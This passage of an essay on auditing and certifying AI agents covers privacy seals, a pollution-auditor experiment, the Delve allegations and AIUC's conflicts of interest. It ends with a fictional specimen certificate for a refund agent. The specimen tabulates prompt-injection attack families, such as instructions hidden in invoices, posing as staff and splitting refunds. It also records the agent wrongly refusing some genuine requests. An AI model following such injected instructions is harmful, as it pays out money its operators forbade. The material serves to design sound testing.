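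Edelman attributes the result to adverse selection. Dubious sites have a lot to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. It relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both sides' figures could be right, because they measured different things. TRUSTe's criteria concerned privacy policies and didn't limit how many emails a site could send or what software it could offer. One certified site, Maxmoolah, had a privacy policy that allowed it to share visitors' email addresses, and a test address given to the site received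 485 emails a week. Edelman's findings therefore partly reflected the difference between TRUSTe's criteria and what visitors thought the seal meant. The paper discloses that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

A rival privacy seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely. Of its 287 sites in the data, 3 were untrustworthy, or about 1 per cent. That is too few to rule out chance, and among sites with forms or downloads the estimate suggested that BBBOnLine's sites were worse. If its sites were better, payment alone can't explain the difference, because its maximum fee was almost as high as TRUSTe's. But its closer examination was slow, and the programme had a backlog of applicants and later closed to new ones.

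TRUSTe had also promised to review its members every year. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe missed more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and 2013. The FTC (2015) also alleged that TRUSTe misrepresented itself as a nonprofit. It had become a for-profit business in 2008 but still let websites describe it as a nonprofit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

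TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid $200,000, which is less than $200 for each missed review. The order also prohibits it from misrepresenting its certification process. Visitors to the websites could hardly have discovered the missed reviews, since a seal looks the same whether or not the yearly review took place. The shop would have the same difficulty noticing a skipped quarterly test of the refund agent.

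### An experiment with auditors' pay

TRUSTe's record doesn't show how much of the trouble came from the certifier's source of income. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence of how that source matters. Factories there with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change how some of these auditors got their work and pay.

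Under the old system's safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. The researchers concluded that auditors often weren't taking all the measurements.

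The study covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system that ran for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the measurements.
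- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles. When the engineers repeated the measurements, 59 per cent exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by roughly 80 per cent, to about 5 per cent.

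Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Those plants also reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out about it.

Each of these plants got all four changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Other evidence in the paper suggests that the accuracy bonus helped by itself, but that part wasn't randomised. Duflo and her co-authors also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. 3ie, a development-research organisation that helped fund the study, reported that Gujarat's regulator was changing its rules in response.

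AI certification would need a different kind of recheck. An engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later and expect a fairly similar reading, but two honest teams attacking the same refund agent may get very different results because one thought of a better attack. The second team would first have to replay the recorded attacks on a saved copy of the agent to check whether the original testers reported their results truthfully. It could then try its own attacks to see what they missed.

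### The allegations against Delve

Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. An independent auditor is supposed to examine each company. In March 2026, an anonymous writer who said their employer was a Delve client alleged that Delve had been doing the auditors' work itself.

According to *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), the company gave clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened. It allegedly also wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions, and audit firms then signed the reports without real checks. DeepDelver's employer could publish a complete "trust page" about its security before doing any of the work. The page listed a penetration test (a simulated break-in) and data-recovery exercises that the employer never carried out.

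The writer was also involved, since their employer knowingly adopted inaccurate security policies because it didn't have time to rewrite them. Delve had cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 and included help with ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if everything else had been free, the penetration test would have cost only $30 an hour, which should have made any buyer suspicious.

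Other evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet of clients' audit reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an analysis that found nearly identical text in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. All 259 Type 2 reports contained identical conclusions from the auditor, including a sentence with a missing word.

Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS, the company says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, that the supposedly fabricated evidence consisted of standard templates, and that customers can choose their auditors. Infinity Compliance reproduces a post in which the company says, "We have never signed an audit report." The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) quotes the founders calling the reports about Delve "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower".

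The claims that Delve fabricated evidence, and that auditors signed conclusions it had written for them, remain unproven. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, and its chief executive, Garry Tan, confirmed that the accelerator had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down (Hills, *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*). This shows that a backer lost confidence in Delve, but not that any particular report was false. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a blog post from a company that sells whistleblowing software, mentions a class action filed in California on 21 April, but filing a lawsuit doesn't prove its allegations either.

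The identical text doesn't show whether anyone tested the controls either. SOC 2 reports normally share standard paragraphs, and a word missing from 259 of them shows only that they came from one template. The auditors' working papers could show whether the controls were tested, because they should record who designed the tests, when the evidence arrived, and whether the conclusions already existed by then.

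Accounting firms undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect their work, and the profession has changed how these reviewers look for this kind of problem. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* doesn't mention Delve, but it warns about audits with identical reports, risk assessments and tests. A reviewer can't tell from a single report that it is a copy, so reviewers who notice warning signs may now compare several, often about five. The shop can't make that comparison because it normally sees only its own supplier's report.

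### AIUC as author, tester, issuer and insurer

Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC raised $15 million for its launch, with the stated goal of building the insurance, audit and certification infrastructure for AI agents. The company writes the AIUC-1 criteria, tests the agents by attacking them, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser considers this combination the most important structural question about the scheme.

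Each supplier chooses the outside firm that audits its controls. Sensiba named five other auditors when it announced its provisional accreditation, so a supplier who finds one too strict can choose another. AIUC carries out the attack tests itself, which prevents suppliers from shopping around for an easy tester but also means that nobody outside AIUC routinely checks how hard it attacked.

Zeltser compares certificates paid for by vendors to credit ratings. Companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them, and this contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A study cited by Duflo and colleagues compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

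AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict that rating agencies lack. AIUC bears the losses if it certifies and insures a bad agent. This argument is serious but depends on the details of the insurance.

Suppose AIUC would earn €20,000 from an agent that should have failed, and the agent's weakness adds five percentage points to the chance of a €500,000 claim. The expected extra loss is €25,000, so an insurer that bears all of it should refuse the certificate. If AIUC passes half the risk to other insurers, its own expected loss falls to €12,500, and it would make money by certifying the agent. It would also make money if the supplier bought no insurance from it. (All of these amounts are invented.)

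Even an insurer that keeps the whole risk can certify the weak agent and charge a higher premium. The shop would see the same certificate as for a strong agent. Small losses may not affect the insurer. If the policy pays only for incidents above €10,000, a fraudster could take €190 at a time for weeks without causing a claim.

AIUC's tests can still have value despite a conflict of interest, and a certificate holder can describe them fairly. KPMG has an AIUC-1 certificate for an agent that interviews KPMG employees. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG told CFO Dive that the certification is "evidence of rigor" but doesn't eliminate risk.

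### What claims data would show

To support its argument with data, AIUC would need to publish how many certified agents it insures, what share of the losses it keeps, and which incidents its policies exclude. For each claim, including those it refused to pay, it could give the amount, the type of attack and whether its tests had covered that type.

The most direct check would be for an outside firm to attack random samples of certified agents that AIUC insures and certified agents that it doesn't. If the uninsured agents failed noticeably more often, AIUC is probably stricter when its own money is at risk. That would support the founders' argument about incentives, but a shop whose supplier had no AIUC policy could rely less on the certificate. Similar failure rates would be harder to interpret, because suppliers who expect trouble may be more likely to buy insurance.

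Comparing certified agents with similar uncertified ones would show whether the certificate predicts fewer losses. Edelman applied a similar test to TRUSTe. The comparison would need a lot of data. If 4 per cent of uncertified agents and 2 per cent of certified ones caused a claim each year, researchers would need about 1,100 agents in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference within a year. With 100 in each group, they would need about eleven years.

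Other insurers' prices could give an earlier hint. An insurer that earns nothing from AIUC-1 certificates has no reason to overrate them. If several such insurers charged less for the same cover when an agent was certified, they would at least be risking their own money on the expectation that certified agents cause lower losses.

### Which remedies would help

Outside accreditation would fill a gap, since AIUC currently accredits its own auditors, but it may not be enough. Gujarat's auditors had to be certified by the regulator and nominally faced severe penalties, yet many of their readings were false. An accreditor that checks only qualifications and procedures could miss false results at an AI testing firm, so it would also have to repeat some of the tests.

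Assigning auditors at random stops suppliers from picking the most lenient one. AIUC-1 already has enough audit firms to do this, although the firms would have to give up control over which clients they get. AIUC would still run the attack tests, so the scheme would also need to bring in other testing firms and assign them at random.

With pooled payment, suppliers pay the scheme, which pays the auditors. Duflo and her co-authors argue that random assignment doesn't work well if the fee is too low to cover the audit. A generous fee has to be combined with rechecks, because otherwise the auditor can keep the money and skip the measurements. Whoever runs the pool also has to be independent. If AIUC ran it, the auditors would still depend on a company that earns money from certificates.

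Publishing failure rates costs the least, but the rates are easy to misread. TRUSTe's 12 per cent failure rate might reflect strict examiners or an unusually bad group of applicants. AIUC helps companies fix gaps before it tests them, so its failure rate could be close to zero even if its tests were hard. A more useful number is the share of certified agents that fail a surprise recheck by a different firm, published along with the number of rechecks.

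These rechecks are probably the best remedy to start with, because they make the other remedies more effective and don't have to cover every agent. If a scheme rechecks a random 20 per cent of certificates, an auditor who wrongly passes ten agents has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Customers could also pay for a recheck themselves and choose the firm that does it. If a round of attack tests costs €5,000 and the refund agent's supplier has 300 customers, each would pay about €17. The supplier would have to permit the tests, and someone would have to organise the customers, most of whom would probably prefer to wait for others to pay.

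## What a certificate limited to its evidence would say

The shop and any firm that rechecks a certificate need to know exactly what the first firm tested. The sample certificate below gives that information for the refund agent. Its issuer, dates and results are fictional. The right-hand column is commentary and wouldn't appear on a real certificate.

### A specimen certificate

| Field | Entry in the certificate | What a reader might wrongly assume without it |
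|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Specimen Testing Ltd. No outside body has accredited it to test AI agents. | A regulator or standards body stands behind the result |
| Issuer's interests | The supplier chose the issuer and paid it €15,000. The issuer hopes to win the renewal but sells the supplier nothing else. | Nobody involved gains from a pass |
| System | Refund agent 4.2, with the rented model's version of 14 January 2027 and the instructions of 22 February 2027. It can look up orders, refund the card used for the order and pass cases to staff. It has no memory. The payment service limits automatic refunds to €200 each and €2,000 a day. | The result covers every version, including one with more tools |
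| Boundary | A test copy of the supplier's standard set-up. Excludes each shop's own settings, the staff who approve larger refunds and the payment company's security. | The result covers the agent as this shop runs it |
| Access | The issuer read the instructions, configuration and payment logs. The AI developer did not let it inspect the model. | The issuer saw everything it wanted to see |
| Criteria | Specimen Refund Criteria, version 1.2. Automatic refunds must stay within both payment limits. In each attack family, at most 4 of 20 searches may lead to a forbidden refund. | A pass means that no attack worked |
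| Terms | The terms for attacks follow NIST AI 100-2 (2025). NIST took no part in the assessment. | NIST approved the agent |
| Threat model | An outsider who can email text and documents, read the replies and try up to 50 times. The attacker can't see the agent's instructions and has no staff account. Two testers used attack software running on Gemini 4 Argon. | The agent also resists insiders and attackers with better software |
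| Attack tests | 6 of 100 searches led to a forbidden refund. A separate table gives the results by family. | All kinds of attack are equally unlikely to work |
| Payment limits | The testers sent 80 excessive requests straight to the payment service, as if they controlled the agent. It rejected all 80. With the limits switched off, all 80 went through. | The limits work only if the agent obeys its instructions |
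| Honest customers | The agent wrongly refused 9 of 300 genuine requests. | The agent stops attackers without turning customers away |
| Not tested | Instructions hidden in photographs, attacks spread over several days, tampering with the model or other outside software, and customers who lie about damaged goods. | The testers looked for these and found nothing |
| Not covered | Fairness, privacy and compliance with any law. | An agent that passes one kind of test is good in other ways too |
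| Test dates | 1 to 12 March 2027 | The tests are as recent as the advertisement |
| Validity | 22 March to 21 June 2027 | The certificate lasts as long as the badge is on the website |
| Reassessment triggers | A new model version, tool, data source or refund limit; use by a different kind of business; a new attack that works on the agent; a much stronger model for attackers. | The result will hold until the expiry date |
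| Open findings | Staff who approve larger refunds see only the agent's summary of the case. The supplier will add the original order by 30 April 2027. | The supplier has nothing left to fix |
| Responsible person | The supplier's head of product, who must report changes to the issuer within two working days. | The issuer is watching the agent itself |
| Status | Valid with conditions on 22 March 2027. Entry 0417 in the issuer's public register shows the current status. | A certificate that hasn't expired is still in force |

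In each search, the testers pursued one goal with up to 50 emails. They revised each email after reading the agent's reply and stopped at the first success.

| Attack family | Searches | Emails sent | Successful searches | Largest forbidden payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in an attached invoice | 20 | 880 | 3 | €190 |
| Customer posing as a member of staff | 20 | 970 | 1 | €120 |
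| Instructions in code, such as base64 | 20 | 1,000 | 0 | None |
| Large refund split into small ones | 20 | 925 | 2 | €570 |
| Email forged to look like a payment notice | 20 | 1,000 | 0 | None |

### Where the fields come from

Many of these fields match requirements in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026). The paper extracts 43 requirements for audits of AI systems from 74 studies, selected from 2,890 records. It uses "robustness" to mean resistance to both attacks and accidental disturbances. Under these requirements, an auditor should disclose who selected and pays for the audit, what it excludes, what the auditor couldn't inspect, and when the conclusion should be reassessed.

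The researchers then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement, and 81 per cent of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". Comments from two respondents led to a 44th requirement, that the auditor explain how limited access to models and services supplied by other companies restricts the conclusion. This is why the specimen mentions that the issuer couldn't inspect the rented model.

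The survey can't show which fields matter most, because agreement with individual requirements ranged only from 72 to 88 per cent. About 8 per cent of the people invited replied, 57 per cent of the final sample were aged 18 to 24, and 40 per cent had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness. The accounting firm Deloitte provided some of the funding but had no part in the design or analysis. Most importantly, the requirements haven't yet been tried in a real audit, so nobody knows whether they would lead to better audits or fewer misled buyers.

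AIUC proposed a shorter record in its submission to the Financial Stability Board. The record would list the tested configuration and its approved uses, the version of the criteria, the date and scope of testing, open findings, monitoring duties and reassessment triggers, the accountable person, and the system's current status. That status could be approved, conditionally approved, restricted, suspended, retired or due for reassessment.

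AIUC suggested this as a record for financial institutions to keep about their own systems, but most of it works equally well on a supplier's certificate. The record has no line for who paid the assessor, although AIUC argues elsewhere in the submission that conflicts of interest should be transparent. The specimen adds that line and the results for each attack family.

### Reading the results

The testers sent 4,775 hostile emails and six succeeded, so the supplier could truthfully advertise that 0.13 per cent of hostile emails succeeded. But 6 per cent of searches succeeded, as did 15 per cent of the searches that hid instructions in an invoice. The shop can calculate all three rates from the table. The two families with no successes had only 20 searches each, so by the calculation used earlier for failed searches, their true success rates could be as high as about 14 per cent.

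The pass mark is lenient. A shop that considers 4 successes in 20 unacceptable can reject the agent even though it passed, but only because the certificate includes both the pass mark and the results.

Two of the tests follow advice in AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), a draft from an association of companies and experts in anti-malware testing. The guidelines cover products that protect agents, but the same problems arise when testing an agent. Testers should first confirm that an attack causes harm when the protection is off. A €5,000 request that fails because of a typing error doesn't test the payment limit. AMTSO also wants testers to report separately how often a product blocks legitimate activity. An agent that refused every refund would pass all the attack tests but be useless to the shop.

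HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, already publishes a page on what its AI security certification leaves out. The certification doesn't cover risks such as unfair bias or harm to people, and it isn't a complete assessment against the EU AI Act or a replacement for ISO/IEC 42001. HITRUST adds that the certification is "not exhaustive", which is true of every certificate. Naming a specific gap is more useful. If a shop knows that nobody tested its AI system on photographs, it can send every request that includes one to staff.

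The status line is necessary because a certificate can be valid and suspended at the same time. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) set up a certification scheme for IT products based on the Common Criteria. Under it, a suspension limits how a company can promote and use the product but doesn't affect the certificate's validity. The holder must tell its customers about the suspension, and the EU's cybersecurity agency publishes it. If the certifier narrows the scope, it must withdraw the certificate and issue a new one, so that customers don't rely on the old scope.

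Under an amendment to that regulation, available on EUR-Lex, a change in the threats can require a reassessment even if the product hasn't changed. If the product fails the reassessment, the certifier withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. The amendment supports including a change in the threats among the specimen's triggers, where it is one of the less obvious ones.

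### Four advertisements, rewritten

| Advertisement | Strongest claim that the specimen supports |
|---|---|
| "Secure against prompt injection" | "In its standard set-up, no email can make refund agent 4.2 pay more than €200 in one automatic refund, or €2,000 in a day, while the payment service enforces its limits. Within those limits, instructions hidden in invoices caused forbidden refunds in 3 of 20 searches in March 2027." |
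| "NIST-compliant" | "The test report uses the attack terms in NIST's 2025 glossary, AI 100-2. NIST took no part in the assessment." |
| "Certified safe" | "Specimen Testing Ltd certified that refund agent 4.2 met version 1.2 of its refund criteria in March 2027. The certificate expires on 21 June 2027. The issuer's register shows whether it is still in force." |
| "Independently verified" | "Specimen Testing Ltd, which the supplier chose and paid, attacked the agent and confirmed that the payment limits work. It sells the supplier nothing else." |

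The first rewrite is in one way stronger than the original, because it gives the shop a maximum daily loss from automatic refunds.

The evidence supports very little of the claim "NIST-compliant", so the supplier might as well drop it. The certificate also can't call the agent "safe", because the criteria cover only forbidden refunds. An agent could meet all of them and still give customers dangerous advice about a faulty lamp.

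"Independently verified" is the closest to the truth, because the issuer is a third party in ISO's sense and did confirm facts about the tested system. The rewrite adds who paid and which facts the issuer confirmed.

### Whether the detail helps attackers

A supplier may object that the results by attack family would show a fraudster where to start. Anyone can already try these general types of attack, but knowing which ones work saves time. The open finding is more dangerous to disclose, because it reveals how to mislead the staff who approve large refunds.

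The specimen is therefore the version for buyers who have agreed to keep it confidential. The information could be divided as follows:

- **Public:** the system's version and limits, the issuer's interests, the criteria, the threat model, the untested families, the dates, the triggers and the status. The results would also be public, but without the names of families that still work. The public version would mention one open finding about the approval of larger refunds and its deadline.
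- **For buyers under confidentiality:** the names of those families, the full finding, the relevant settings, and examples of attacks that the supplier has already fixed.
- **In the issuer's records:** the emails that worked, the complete logs and a saved copy of the agent, so that another firm can recheck the results.

The public version should show where the issuer has withheld something, so that readers don't mistake a gap for a clean result. Once the supplier has fixed a weakness and the testers have confirmed the repair, the issuer can also publish the name of the family. AMTSO likewise recommends that testers redact details that would help attackers, but keep raw prompts and logs long enough for others to check disputed results.

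A weakness that the supplier has no plan to fix is harder to deal with. The issuer could set a deadline, perhaps 90 days, after which it publishes the name anyway. Some suppliers would refuse those terms, but without a deadline a supplier could keep an embarrassing result secret indefinitely by never fixing the weakness.

### Buyers who read only the seal

Many buyers will never open the certificate, so the issuer can put the most important limits on the seal itself: "Refund agent 4.2. Payment limits tested March 2027. Expires 21 June 2027." It could also forbid the supplier to display the seal without those words, and link the seal to the public register.

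AIUC suggests that machine-readable records may make assessments easier to reuse and compare, although it wouldn't require them. If the shop's purchasing system could read the specimen, it could warn the buyer when the installed version no longer matched the tested one, or when the issuer suspended the certificate.

The details can also help buyers who don't read them. If one of the supplier's 300 customers notices that nobody tested photographs and insists on a test, the other 299 benefit when the supplier fixes what the testers find.

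Researchers could easily test whether a longer seal works by showing some buyers the word "certified" and others the three short sentences, then asking both groups what the testers had examined. If both groups thought the whole agent was secure, the issuer would need a different design, or should perhaps stop offering a seal.

### Competition from vaguer certificates

A supplier who can choose between "certified secure" and "3 of 20 attacks by invoice succeeded" will usually prefer the first, so a certifier that publishes the test result may lose customers to one that doesn't. HITRUST's page shows that a certifier can publish limits on the scope of its certification and stay in business, but publishing a paying customer's test failures is much riskier.

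Within a single scheme, the solution is to require the same fields from every certifier. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that certification bodies set common requirements for evidence, reporting, disclosure of access and reassessment, but keep tests and thresholds flexible. Certifiers could still compete on price or skill, but not by leaving out failures.

A supplier could still move to a scheme with fewer requirements, so buyers have to apply some of the pressure. A large retailer could refuse any certificate that lacks results by attack family, and a small shop could at least ask for them. Insurers and regulators could do the same.

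Good suppliers also have a reason to want detailed certificates. An agent could pass the specimen's payment test only if its payment service enforced the €200 limit, and the supplier of such an agent would want buyers to know the limit is enforced. Detailed certificates would therefore probably attract the stronger suppliers first, while weaker ones would keep buying vague certificates for as long as buyers accepted them.
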